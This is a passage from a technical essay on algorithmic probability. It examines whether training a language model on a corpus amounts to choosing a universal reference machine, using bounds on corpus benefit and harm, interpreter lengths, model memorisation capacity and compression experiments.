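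Post-training, which is further training on selected conversations and tasks, changes the model's parameters, so it can do things that a prompt can't. It can reweight sources, as in the two-coin experiment, and add new ones. Huang and colleagues note that small models can learn some tasks in post-training that they failed to learn from their corpus. A finished chatbot's prior therefore depends on both its corpus and a second, much more deliberately chosen dataset. To isolate the effect of the corpus, researchers have to test a base model, which has had no post-training, or train their own networks.

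### Evidence for the effect of the corpus

The cleanest experiments change only the training data. Genewein and colleagues trained several types of network on sequences of 256 binary digits. Each sequence was made of segments, each generated by a coin with its own bias. The networks received only the digits, so they had to infer when the coin had switched. The researchers varied the process that placed the switches. One process put a switch at the midpoint of the sequence with probability 1/2, then did the same for each half, and so on. Another put switches at regular intervals. A third followed a different random rule, for which an exact Bayesian algorithm is also known.

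The networks learned the prior of the process that generated their data. Those trained on regular switches learned to anticipate each one. On the two random processes, the best networks of nearly every type came close to the exact Bayesian algorithm. *Algorithmic Compression* reports that their total log loss over a sequence differed from the algorithm's by around a hundredth of a bit.

Genewein and colleagues also tested the networks on segments of uniformly random length, which matched neither random process. Networks trained on the third process performed almost exactly like the Bayesian algorithm for that process, including its errors. Networks trained on the midpoint process performed slightly better than the Bayesian algorithm for that process, and the more closely a network had matched the process in training, the worse it tended to perform on the new segments. The architectures were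 the same throughout, so the differences in prior must come from the data. These sources are far simpler than text, but text has no exact Bayesian predictor to compare a network with.

Most of the evidence for language models is less direct. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) predicted that training on next-token prediction would affect answers even in tasks with a single correct answer. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. When the shift is known, only one message fits, so the prior should make no difference. But if a network makes small errors in shifting, several messages remain possible, and the prior favours the most ordinary one. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the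 answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely series of words.

OpenAI later trained a model, o1, to reason step by step before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested a preview version and found that its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The model was much less sensitive to how common a task was. On the original tests, it did about equally well on common tasks and on rare variants, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Differences reappeared on harder problems. With less likely messages, o1 was better at undoing a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than a shift of 12. It formed second-letter acronyms almost perfectly but used far more reasoning tokens on them than on first-letter ones.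 Reasoning training seems to have weakened the influence of the corpus without removing it, although o1 may have differed from the earlier models in other ways.

These models are old, and their scores don't show how accurate current models are. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) suggests that part of the problem was a low weight rather than a missing ability. It tests automatically written instructions that spell out a strategy for a task. On shift ciphers, these instructions helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because they covered what to do when a letter moves past the end of the alphabet. If those shifts had been entirely outside the models' support, no instruction should have helped.

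Studies of word frequency also find that language models do better with common words than with rare ones, with exceptions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Niu and colleagues that language models copy a series of rare tokens less accurately than a series of common ones, although copying requires no knowledge of what the tokens mean. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) compares models' grammatical judgements on sentences with common and rare words. In one test of what a word like "himself" can refer to, the average accuracy of seven base models fell from 66.4% with common words to 55.6% with the rarest. Post-training can't explain this drop, because base models haven't had any. In a test of the choice between "that" and a question word, average accuracy was 95.5% with common words and 96.0% with the rarest.

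None of these studies of existing models changed a corpus, so other properties of rare text could be responsible. For example, rare tokens tend to be longer, and more of them begin with a capital letter. Huang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by changing only how often a task appeared in a realistic corpus. This change was enough to determine whether a model of a given size learned the task.

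### Convergence between models

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that neural networks are converging on a shared internal representation of the world, even when some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If the corpus sets the prior, we might instead expect models with different corpora to differ. Huh and colleagues compared networks by checking which items in a given set each one represented as most similar to one another. More capable language models agreed more closely with vision models, though the agreement was far from complete.

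Two models can represent the world in the same way and still have different priors. Predictors A and B, for example, distinguish the same two rules but weight them differently. Models with a shared representation would draw similar distinctions between things, but they could still assign those things different probabilities.

Researchers can compare models' prior weights by using prompts that contain no evidence. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift had produced each one. A random string fits all 26 shifts equally well, so any consistent preference must come from the model. Each model had clear preferences, which differed from those of the others. Google's Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single shift. Cheng and colleagues suggest this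 might reflect the fame of the Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of three. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts. The researchers did not trace the preferences to the training corpora, which may not be the only cause because all three models had also been post-trained.

The mixture result also gives a reason to expect some convergence between predictors trained on different corpora. Suppose that two corpora contain the same sources and that no source is more than k times as frequent in one as in the other. Each term of one mixture is then at least 1/k of the matching term in the other, so the total log losses of the two ideal predictors differ by at most log2(k) bits on any sequence. Even if some frequencies differ by a factor of 1,000, the limit is about 10 bits. This is the invariance theorem's counterpart for corpora. After a long prompt,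 the two predictors would usually make similar predictions, but on a short prompt they could disagree as sharply as the three models did about the random strings. If one corpus lacks a source that the other contains, no k satisfies the condition, so the limit doesn't apply.

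## Whether reading a corpus amounts to choosing a machine

Two people can reason in the same way and still expect different things because one of them has seen more. In an example from *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Fred walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3 and expects the next number to be 4. His companion Scott already knows that the next house is number 5, so he gives more weight to the idea that the street uses only prime numbers. Fred and Scott could have started with the same prior, which Scott then updated on one more observation, but to someone who knows only about the first three houses, Scott seems to have an odd prior.

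The first premise is the same claim applied to a corpus, with earlier reading acting as the prior. We can test it first on an ideal inductor, which has unlimited computing power and uses M_U to predict new text after reading a finite corpus D. If the premise holds for this inductor, some other universal machine has a prior that gives the same predictions without any reading.

### Building the machine

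We can construct such a machine, V_D, from U. V_D runs U on its input and compares the output with D, symbol by symbol, without printing it. If the output differs from D, V_D prints nothing. If it matches D to the end, V_D prints whatever U produces after that.

Suppose D is 0101. A program that makes U alternate between 0 and 1 forever makes V_D do the same, because the alternation continues after the first four digits. A program that makes U print only zeros makes V_D print nothing, because the second zero conflicts with the 1 in D.

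The output of V_D begins with x exactly when the output of U begins with D followed by x. These events have the same probability when the input is random. If M_D is the prior of V_D, then for every nonempty string x

M_D(x) = M_U(Dx).

V_D is also universal by adjunction. For any machine T, let T′ be a machine that prints D and then behaves like T. U has an interpreter r for T′, so the input rp makes U print D followed by T(p). On the same input, V_D removes D and prints T(p), so r is an interpreter for T on V_D.

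The predictions match too. The probability that M_D assigns to y after x is M_D(xy)/M_D(x), which equals M_U(Dxy)/M_U(Dx), the probability that M_U assigns to y after Dx.

Changing the machine has the same effect as applying Bayes' rule. If a hypothesis ν has weight w in M_U, its weight in M_D is w·ν(D), where ν(D) is the probability it gives D. Suppose one hypothesis has a 50-bit code on U and gives D a probability of 2^(−1400), while another has a 300-bit code and gives D a probability of 2^(−1000). On U, the first has an advantage of 250 bits. On V_D, the bits needed to encode D are added, so the totals are 1,450 and 1,300 bits and the second has an advantage of 150 bits.

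### Normalisation

Few random programs make U print a long corpus, so V_D almost always prints nothing. M_D's probabilities for 0 and 1 as the first digit therefore add up to at most M_U(D), which could be as low as 2^(−1,000,000) for a corpus of a million random bits. The ratio between the two probabilities is correct, but both are tiny, so M_D's log loss on the first digit includes M_U's entire log loss on D.

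Dividing by M_U(D) removes this cost. The result is the ordinary conditional probability

M_U(x|D) = M_U(Dx)/M_U(D).

Dividing by M_U(D) scales every probability by the same number, so the ratios between continuations don't change. But the result may not be lower-semicomputable, as Young notes. A program can produce rising estimates of both M_U(Dx) and M_U(D), but a rise in the estimate of M_U(D) lowers the estimate of the ratio, so the ratio is no longer approximated from below. There may therefore be no machine whose prior is exactly the normalised one.

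We can avoid the problem by multiplying by a power of two instead. Let 2^k be the largest power of two for which 2^k·M_U(D) is at most 1. Multiplying by a fixed whole number preserves lower-semicomputability, so by the result of Wood and colleagues some monotone machine gives each nonempty x the probability 2^k·M_U(Dx). This prior is universal in the exact sense, and its total log loss is within one bit of the normalised version's. The machine exists even though no general method can find k. Normalisation therefore makes almost no difference to the premise.

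### The most a corpus can save

To measure how much reading D can help with later text, let L(x) be M_U's total log loss on x, and let L(x|D) be its loss on x after reading D. Losses add up, so L(Dx) = L(D) + L(x|D).

Consider a machine that reads a code for a number n, runs U on the rest of its input, and discards the first n symbols of the output. The code must be self-delimiting, which means that the machine can tell where it ends. Let K_U(n) be the length of the shortest such code for n, which is at most 2·log2(n) plus a constant. If n is the length of D, written |D|, this machine prints x whenever U would print Dx. The machine is one of those in the mixture M_U, so for some constant c that depends only on U,

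L(x) ≤ L(Dx) + K_U(|D|) + c.

If we replace L(Dx) with L(D) + L(x|D) and rearrange, we get

L(x) − L(x|D) ≤ L(D) + K_U(|D|) + c.

The left side is the number of bits that D saves on x. On the right, L(D) exceeds K_U(D), the length of the shortest program for D, by at most a constant. A corpus can therefore save at most about K_U(D) bits on later text, however long that text is.

A text that repeats the corpus comes close to this limit. In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) consider a stream of identical images, each 512 pixels square with about 16.8 million possible colours per pixel. If the image is random, describing it takes about 6.3 million bits, so the usual convergence bound allows M_U millions of errors on the stream. But after one image, M_U should predict the same image again, and Chernov and colleagues prove that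 only a constant number of errors remain. Seeing the first image saves 6.3 million bits only once, because without it M_U would have needed those bits to encode the next copy and very few to encode the later ones.

### The most a corpus can cost

A corpus D can also mislead, either because it contains only false statements or because someone wrote it to make the inductor predict wrongly. This does little damage, because M_U always assigns some probability to the hypothesis that what follows is unrelated to D.

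We can turn that hypothesis into a machine. It reads a code for n and runs U until U has printed n symbols. It then abandons that run and starts U afresh on the rest of its input. If n is |D|, the first run prints D with probability M_U(D), and the second run prints x with probability M_U(x). The runs use separate random bits, so we can multiply these probabilities. Since M_U includes the restarting machine in its mixture,

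M_U(Dx) ≥ 2^(−K_U(|D|) − c)·M_U(D)·M_U(x).

Dividing both sides by M_U(D) and taking logarithms gives

L(x|D) ≤ L(x) + K_U(|D|) + c.

Reading D can therefore add at most about K_U(|D|) bits to the total loss on all later text. K_U(|D|) is at most 2·log2(|D|) plus a constant, so for a corpus of 10 trillion binary digits the limit is about 86 bits plus a constant, whatever the corpus contains. A corpus of that size could save trillions of bits if its contents were hard to compress and relevant to the later text.

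Chernov and colleagues prove a more general bound for new text from a computable source μ. After D, M_U's total excess loss over μ is at most K_U(μ|D) + K_U(|D|), up to a constant, where K_U(μ|D) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ given D as an extra input. If D is irrelevant, K_U(μ|D) is about the same as K_U(μ), and M_U keeps nearly its original guarantee. If D contains a program for the digits of π and the new text consists of those digits, K_U(μ|D) is close to zero.

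The proof uses a restarting mixture like the one above, except that after |D| symbols it gives more weight to sources that are easy to describe given D. Chernov and colleagues show that the logarithmic term cannot be removed in general, but they prove a finer bound that replaces the length of D with a measure of how untypical D is of the source μ. If the corpus and the later text are both typical output of one source, this bound does not grow with the corpus.

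The logarithmic term arises because M_U has to infer where the corpus ends. Putting the corpus on an extra input tape, as Ebtekar and colleagues propose, gives the machine the boundary. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) points out that background knowledge on such a tape never misleads, because a program can ignore the tape. The penalty for a useless corpus is then only a constant.

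### A long run of zeros

A corpus of 731,294 zeros tests both bounds. A short program prints zeros forever, so the probability M_U gives a run of zeros stays above a fixed positive constant however long the run gets. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* shows that after n identical symbols, M_U gives the other symbol a probability of 2^(−K_U(n)), up to a constant factor. Most numbers of this size have no code much shorter than 20 bits, so if the next symbol is a 1, encoding it takes roughly 20 bits. Without the corpus, it would take a small constant number of bits. The harm is therefore about K_U(|D|), and the bound on it is nearly tight.

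The probability has to be this low for most values of n. "The first 1 comes after exactly n zeros" describes a different event for each n, and the probabilities of these events add up to at most 1. M_U can't give every stopping point a large probability, so it gives more to those with short descriptions. If the corpus had 2^20 (1,048,576) zeros, M_U would give a much higher probability to a 1 coming next. The paper observes that after a long run of sunrises, M_U would give the sun failing to rise a higher probability on day 2^20 than on a typical nearby day.

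The corpus of zeros can't save much either. Its loss L(D) is a constant, so the saving is at most K_U(|D|) plus a constant. The saving can come close to this limit. Suppose the new text has 317,282 zeros and then a 1. Without the corpus, M_U needs about 18 bits to encode the position of the 1. With the corpus, the 1 comes after exactly 2^20 zeros, a number with a much shorter description. The corpus therefore saves most of those bits, although its length is the only information it contains about the position of the 1.

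### Which priors belong to some machine

V_D is an example of a more general correspondence between reweighting hypotheses and changing machines. M_U is a mixture over all monotone machines. Conversely, Wood and colleagues prove that any mixture is exactly the prior of some universal machine, except on the empty string, if it gives positive weight to every lower-semicomputable semimeasure and some program can approximate its weights from below.

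The construction assigns codes to each hypothesis according to its weight. A hypothesis with weight 3/8, for example, could have one code of two bits and another of three, since 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. If the weights add up to at most 1, we can choose the codes so that none is the beginning of another. The machine reads a code and then runs that code's hypothesis on the rest of its input.

We can also change the odds on programs directly. Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, replaces the fair coin flips in the definition of M_U with any computable distribution in which no single infinite input has positive probability. The machine must be compatible with the distribution, meaning that its code for every other machine has positive probability. Sterkenburg proves that the compatible universal machines together produce exactly the same set of priors as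 all universal machines do with fair coin flips.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, reached a similar theorem independently. They wanted to train networks on the output of random programs and to draw useful programs more often than fair coin flips would. Let Q be the distribution from which they draw programs. The theorem has three conditions:

- Q is a computable probability distribution.
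- Q gives every finite string a positive probability of being the start of the program.
- The probability of the first n bits of any infinite program approaches zero as n grows.

Under these conditions, there is a universal machine V such that running programs from Q on U gives exactly the prior M_V.

The proof runs arithmetic coding backwards. V receives fair coin flips, decodes them into a program distributed according to Q, and runs that program on U. Suppose each bit of a program from Q is 0 with probability 0.9. Ten zeros in a row then correspond to about 1.5 coin flips on V, and ten ones to about 33. Programs with many zeros need few coin flips, but every program remains possible.

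The first condition requires probabilities that add up. Grau-Moya and colleagues consider giving each string q of ℓ bits the weight 4^(−ℓ). Every string then has positive weight, but the weights of its two one-bit extensions add up to only half its own. On a sequence of fair coin flips, M_U's probability for the digit that occurs next approaches 1/2, as it should. With the 4^(−ℓ) weights, that probability falls below 1/3 infinitely often.

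*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* bases its case for vast, diverse corpora on this theorem. If a corpus is a biased sample of program outputs and the distribution satisfies the theorem's conditions, the bias does no lasting harm. But the paper acknowledges that even very large datasets of human text don't cover the output of every computable program.

No finite corpus can establish that the second condition holds. Suppose two distributions agree except that one gives a certain program probability 2^(−1000) and the other gives it zero. Corpora sampled from the two would almost certainly show no detectable difference. A predictor trained on such a corpus must therefore get its weight for that program from something other than the corpus. The ideal inductor gets it from U, which has every program in its support before any training.

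### Separate documents

V_D treats the corpus as one long string, but developers usually have a collection of documents whose order means little. If the documents are sorted alphabetically, an inductor that reads them as one string will learn to predict alphabetical order. Young therefore proposes hierarchical Solomonoff induction, which treats the documents as separate samples from an unknown common source.

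The method starts with a prior over machines, called a hyperprior. Each universal machine V has a weight H(V) and makes predictions with its own universal prior M_V. After a set of documents d1, d2 and so on, the weight of V becomes

H(V)·M_V(d1)·M_V(d2)·…

The order of the documents can't affect the weights, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. To predict a new document, the method averages the machines' priors using these updated weights. Each machine starts afresh on the new document, but machines that predicted the earlier documents well count for more.

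Young proves that, after any finite dataset, this average is again the prior of a single universal machine. A mixture of universal mixtures is also a universal mixture, and by the theorem of Wood and colleagues it is therefore the prior of some universal machine. So conditioning on the dataset is equivalent to replacing the reference machine with one that predicts such documents better. As with V_D, the equivalence holds without normalisation, which would not change the predictions but could remove lower-semicomputability.

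The usual bound for mixtures then applies to a whole dataset. If the true source has weight 2^(−1000) in the hyperprior, the total excess loss across all documents is at most 1,000 bits.

Young claims that the method is the ideal for learning from sets of sequences. Part of the argument rests on de Finetti's theorem, which represents data whose order doesn't matter as independent samples from an unknown source. Young expects, but does not prove, that the mixtures in this theorem are lower-semicomputable for strings. The equivalence between conditioning and changing machines doesn't depend on whether they are.

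Developers face a similar choice between one string and separate documents when they train language models. They often join documents into long passages, with a marker between them, and can either let the network use earlier documents in a passage to predict later ones or block it from doing so. Young cites a study by Zhao and colleagues in which blocking gave better results. This fits the view that unrelated documents should be separate samples, although it doesn't show that the trained network approximates hierarchical Solomonoff induction.

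### Conditioning and switching

Despite these results, one can still doubt that conditioning on a text is the same operation as switching machines. One reason is that conditioning rules machines out, whereas every universal machine can imitate every other machine. If a text permanently eliminates some hypotheses, it is unclear how a universal machine could reproduce its effect.

The construction of V_D resolves this objection. Reading D eliminates every program whose output conflicts with D, but for each machine T, the machine that prints D and then behaves like T remains. Every hypothesis about what follows D therefore remains too, so conditioning a universal prior on any finite text is equivalent to switching to some machine.

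Conversely, U behaves like any other universal machine V if we condition on U's program beginning with r, an interpreter for V. Among random inputs that begin with r, the probability that U's output begins with x is exactly M_V(x). But a corpus is part of the output, as data to predict. If U's output so far is a manual for V, M_U predicts how the text of the manual will continue, which need not resemble anything that V would print.

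The bound on harm implies that choosing a machine can worsen a prior far more than reading any physically possible corpus can. Let V run U only if its input begins with a million 1s, and let it print zeros forever on any other input. V is universal and has a short description, but its prior loses a million bits more than M_U on any text that begins with 1. A corpus D can impose such a penalty on M_U only if K_U(|D|) is about a million bits. Since K_U(n) is at most 2·log2(n) plus a constant, the corpus would need at least about 2^(500,000) symbols, which is more than could physically exist.

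So corpora of realistic size can produce only some of the possible machines. These machines may predict some texts far better than U does, but they never predict any text much worse.

### What carries over to a trained network

A trained network has no comparable guarantee. The bound on harm depends on the restarting hypothesis, which has a known weight in M_U before the inductor reads anything. Training reserves no such weight for text unrelated to the corpus, so a network's extra loss on unfamiliar text could keep growing with the length of the text. The ideal inductor would need only a limited number of extra bits, however long the text.

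*Algorithmic Compression* concludes that a network can depart arbitrarily from the exact Bayesian predictor outside the training distribution. The Transformers that failed on sequences longer than those in their training are an example.

Networks get some practice at restarting. When training passages contain several unrelated documents, the network has to learn that the text after a marker may have nothing to do with the text before it, and then predict the new document from its general prior. But all of these documents come from the corpus, so the practice doesn't ensure that the network can restart on a kind of text that the corpus lacks.

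For the ideal inductor, it also makes no difference whether D is built into the machine or comes first in the text. For a language model, these correspond roughly to training on a document and putting it in the prompt. *Algorithmic Compression* cites experiments by Lampinen and colleagues in which language models often generalised more broadly from information in the prompt than from the same information in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). A perfect Bayesian mixture would give no reason to expect this difference.

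*Algorithmic Compression* divides a network's expected loss into three parts: the randomness of the source, which no predictor can avoid; the ideal inductor's excess loss over the source; and the gap between the ideal inductor and the network. The bounds on saving and harm apply to the ideal inductor and do not limit this gap. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that networks trained on suitable program outputs would converge to a universal prior, but only if capacity and training are ideal, which they call unrealistic.

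The first premise is therefore exactly true of an ideal inductor. For any finite corpus, V_D is a universal machine that makes the same predictions as M_U after reading the corpus, and Young's result extends this to a set of separate documents. In both cases, the inductor starts with a universal prior, and the corpus only changes the weights. For a trained network, the premise is an analogy, because the network is computable and no universal prior is, so the network's prior can't exactly equal that of any universal machine. The analogy could still be good if training leaves the network with some weight on every source that matters and a limited penalty for unfamiliar text. Neither property follows from the size or variety of the corpus, so the evidence for them must come from the network itself.

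## How many bits each choice is worth

The second premise is that the choice of corpus is far larger than the choice between two ordinary reference machines. We can compare the two choices in bits by asking how long an interpreter a compact machine would need to make the same predictions. Programmers have written interpreters for several small machines, so we know some of these lengths.

### Interpreters for small machines

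John Tromp invented binary lambda calculus in 2004 to give Kolmogorov complexity concrete values. Its programs are expressions in the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function. In binary, 00 begins the definition of a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a run of 1s ending in a 0 stands for a variable. The number of 1s identifies which definition the variable belongs to. The function that returns its input unchanged is written 0010.

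The reference machine reads one expression from the start of its input and applies it to the rest, so the input can be an interpreter for another machine followed by that machine's program. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives a 232-bit implementation of the reference machine in its own language. That length shows how compact the machine is, but it isn't the constant that bounds how much description lengths can differ between two machines.

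To calculate a constant, we need a second language to compare with the first. Brainfuck is a deliberately minimal one, with eight instructions that mostly move along a tape and change its cells. Tromp's interpreter for it takes 829 bits in a version of binary lambda calculus that reads whole bytes. With three bits of padding and an eight-bit end marker, program lengths on Tromp's machine exceed those in Brainfuck by at most 840 bits. This counts each Brainfuck instruction as an eight-bit character, although three bits would be enough. Counting three bits per instruction would require a slightly different interpreter that could read the packed form.

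In the other direction, ordinary computers can run binary lambda calculus. Tromp's *Lambda interpreter* (IOCCC, 2012), an entry in a contest for obscure C programs, is 650 bytes of C, or 5,200 bits. *Lambda Calculus in 383 Bytes* (Justine, 2022) gives a shorter interpreter in the machine code of standard PCs. But the 383-byte version reads only one bit from each byte of input, so every program becomes eight times as long and the overhead isn't an additive constant. A 521-byte version uses all eight bits of each byte, so its 4,168 bits are a better estimate of the constant.

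A programming language with more features needs a longer interpreter. *LambdaLisp*, an interpreter for a dialect of Lisp, is 163,654 bits long in Tromp's notation, or about 20 kilobytes. Much of that code implements conveniences such as 32-bit arithmetic, classes with inheritance and error traces. The interpreter also contains a library of Lisp code, stored as compressed text. An interpreter for the core of Lisp could be much shorter.

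These lengths are upper bounds on the constant, because someone may find a shorter interpreter. Tromp's Brainfuck interpreter was 893 bits long in 2012 and was later shortened to 829. No general method can determine whether an interpreter is as short as possible.

The difference on a particular string can be far smaller than the constant. Tromp's program for the prime numbers is 167 bits long, and the Haskell expression he quotes is 23 characters, or 184 bits. That is a difference of only 17 bits, although a Haskell interpreter would be very long. The Haskell expression is short partly because it calls library functions that come with the language.

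### The capacity of a trained model

A trained model resembles a programming language with an enormous library. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a model can memorise by training networks on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so encoding it without a trained model takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained network's log loss on a string is 200 bits, the network has memorised 704 − 200 = 504 bits of it.

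The researchers added up these savings over the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with larger datasets. The total rose until it reached a plateau, which they took to be the network's capacity. This capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter across networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

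At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. This extrapolates to a model 400 times larger than the largest one tested this way. Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar test in which another family of Transformers stored about 0.8 bits of random data per parameter. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model would hold 6.4 billion bits.

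Even the highest estimate is tiny compared with the corpus. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, a typical figure for English, the corpus would be 60 terabytes, or 480 trillion bits. The model could hold about one bit for every 520 tokens, or one part in 17,000 of the raw text. Morris and colleagues put the corpus at about 7 terabytes, but that is less than half a byte per token, which seems too low for raw text.

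A corpus contains less information than its raw size, because text is compressible. At one bit per character, the 60 trillion characters would compress to about 60 trillion bits, still around 2,000 times the model's capacity. An ideal inductor could save up to K_U(D) bits by reading the corpus D, but a network of this size could store only a small part of that.

### From capacity to the constant

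The additive constant differs from the number of bits a model memorises. We can bound the constant from above by writing an interpreter that contains the code for running the network and all of its parameters. At 16 bits each, 8 billion parameters take 128 billion bits, and the code adds very little.

An interpreter could also contain the corpus and the training code, and recompute the parameters instead of storing them. For a corpus of web text, this interpreter would be much longer than one that stores the parameters. But if a short program generated the training data, the interpreter could contain that program instead of the corpus, and the constant might be small even for a network with billions of parameters. The number of parameters therefore doesn't determine how far a network's prior is from that of a compact machine.

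To show that a constant is large, we need a lower bound, because an upper bound is also consistent with a small constant. We can get one from strings whose shortest programs are much shorter on the model's machine than on the compact one. If a model encodes some data in m bits fewer than the compact machine's shortest program for it, up to a small overhead, the constant must be at least about m. If the strings were truly random, the number of bits a model memorised would therefore give a lower bound on the constant. Morris and colleagues generated their strings from random seeds, so in principle a short program could regenerate both the strings and the network. Their experiment measures storage capacity well, but it doesn't prove that any of their networks has a large constant.

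Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then memorised less about each passage as they began to learn general patterns. Some of those patterns may follow from short programs that a compact machine could find without the corpus. Others, such as the spellings of words and the names of cities, have no short derivation.

Even so, the constant for a model trained on text is probably far larger than the constants between ordinary machines. If a novel had a complexity of a million bits and a model could recite it from the title, the saving on that one book would be about six times the length of the Lisp interpreter.

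| What the figure describes | Bits | How it relates to the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Running Brainfuck on Tromp's machine | 840 | Upper bound |
| Running binary lambda calculus in C | 5,200 | Upper bound |
| Running Lisp, with its library, on Tromp's machine | 163,654 | Upper bound |
| Capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters | 6.4 to 28.8 billion | Rough estimate |
| The same model's parameters at 16 bits each | 128 billion | Upper bound, apart from the code |
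| 15 trillion tokens of raw text | 480 trillion | Upper bound for an ideal inductor |

If the constant is close to the lowest estimate of capacity, it is about 39,000 times the length of the Lisp interpreter. The premise could hold even if that estimate is far off.

### Paying the constant in a compressed file

Compression makes the constant visible, because a decoder without the model must receive it along with the compressed data. In 2023 Delétang and colleagues compressed images and speech by arithmetic coding, using predictions from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which they kept fixed. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Chinchilla compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size, although its training data was text. PNG, a standard image format, reached 61.7%. For audio, the figures were 21.0% for Chinchilla and 30.3% for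 FLAC, a standard audio format.

These percentages don't count the size of the model. Chinchilla takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and the researchers were compressing only one gigabyte of data. A file that included the parameters would be about 140 times as large as the original images, while the PNG version would take 0.617 gigabytes.

With more data, the model would eventually pay for itself. Let S be the size of its parameters, a the fraction to which the standard format compresses the data, and b the fraction to which the model does. For n gigabytes of data, the two methods give files of the same total size when

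S + b·n = a·n, or n = S/(a − b).

For images, n is 140/(0.617 − 0.480), or about 1,020 gigabytes. For audio, it is 140/(0.303 − 0.210), or about 1,500 gigabytes. The calculation assumes that the percentages stay the same for larger datasets, and it ignores the code of the decoders. The parameters take up 1.12 trillion bits, and Chinchilla saves about 1.1 bits per byte of image data. Even compared with leaving the images uncompressed, it would need about 270 gigabytes of them to offset the size of its parameters.

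The break-even point depends on how compactly we can store the parameters. Morris and colleagues mention that language models can remain useful with fewer than two bits per parameter. At two bits, Chinchilla would take 17.5 gigabytes and break even on about 130 gigabytes of images if its predictions were unchanged. But such coarse rounding would probably worsen its predictions and raise the break-even point.

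A smaller model also takes fewer bits to describe. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2025), Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues trained small Transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio, and on every combination of the three. They compressed one gigabyte of each kind from sources outside the training data. With the parameters included, their best result for audio was 49% of the original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. FLAC's figure in the earlier study was 30.3%, so the audio percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

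The successful models had up to about 20 million parameters, which at 16 bits each take 40 megabytes, or 4% of the test data. If the best audio model was that size, it would have compressed the data to about 45% of its original size, not counting its parameters. Counting them, it would have compressed better than FLAC after roughly 440 megabytes.

But these models did well only on kinds of data they had seen in training. A model trained on text and images could compress new collections of images, such as photographs of faces, but not audio. Chinchilla, which was trained on text, compressed both images and audio well. *Algorithmic Compression* places this change in behavior somewhere between 20 million parameters and the billion-parameter scale, but notes that the composition of the training data may also matter, so we can't attribute the difference to model size alone.

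### Whether to count the parameters

One could object to counting the parameters, because the complexity K_U(x) doesn't include a description of U. If the language model is the reference machine, its parameters shouldn't count either, and Chinchilla's 48.0% would be the right figure.

This is reasonable if we want to know how well a predictor does on new data. The bits in the parameters don't reappear as errors each time someone uses the model. If two people already have Chinchilla, one can send the other an image by sending only the compressed version.

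Someone could choose the machine to suit the data, as with the machine that has 1,000 coin flips built in. The Hutter Prize, a competition to compress a fixed sample of Wikipedia, prevents this by adding the size of the decompressor to the size of the file. Testing a model on data that its developers didn't have when they trained it also guards against this, and doesn't require counting the parameters.

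The sender can also leave the parameters out of the file and still count the bits needed to learn them. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network, use it to encode and decode the first part of the data, train it on that part, and repeat with the next. The receiver recomputes every change to the parameters, so the file needs only the training code and the compressed data. The extra bits needed while the network learns appear as higher log loss early in the data. *Algorithmic Compression* cites experiments by Bornschein and colleagues that evaluate networks this way. But a network that starts untrained gets no help from an earlier corpus. To include that help, the sender would have to transmit the corpus first, which would take trillions of bits.

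The second premise is about the distance between machines, so here we do have to count the parameters. A compact machine needs an 840-bit interpreter to imitate Brainfuck, and at most about 128 billion bits to imitate the 8-billion-parameter model. Counting the interpreter but leaving out the parameters would be inconsistent.

The full constant matters only over a large amount of text, because a prior can't save more bits on a text than the text would otherwise need. Tromp gives a program that lists any string directly, with an overhead of 338 bits plus a short code for the length. A text of 1,000 eight-bit characters therefore needs at most about 8,360 bits on Tromp's machine, and a model can't save more than that on the text, however large its corpus. Running binary lambda calculus in C takes 5,200 bits, which is of the same order. On a single page, the choice between two compact machines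 could therefore in principle matter almost as much as the choice of corpus.

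## Whether any machine or corpus is neutral

A choice can be worth billions of bits without being arbitrary. If most of those bits record facts, they change predictions for a good reason. The third premise is that a corpus also favours some hypotheses for reasons unconnected with evidence. To judge whether this sets a corpus apart from a reference machine, we need to know what a neutral choice would be. "Neutral" can mean at least four things:

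- Small: a short description specifies the choice completely.
- Free of special cases: no individual string gets a short code without a general rule to explain it. The machine with 1,000 coin flips built in fails this test.
- Invariant: predictions stay the same if we rename or regroup the things they are about.
- Uninformed: the choice contains no information about the actual world.

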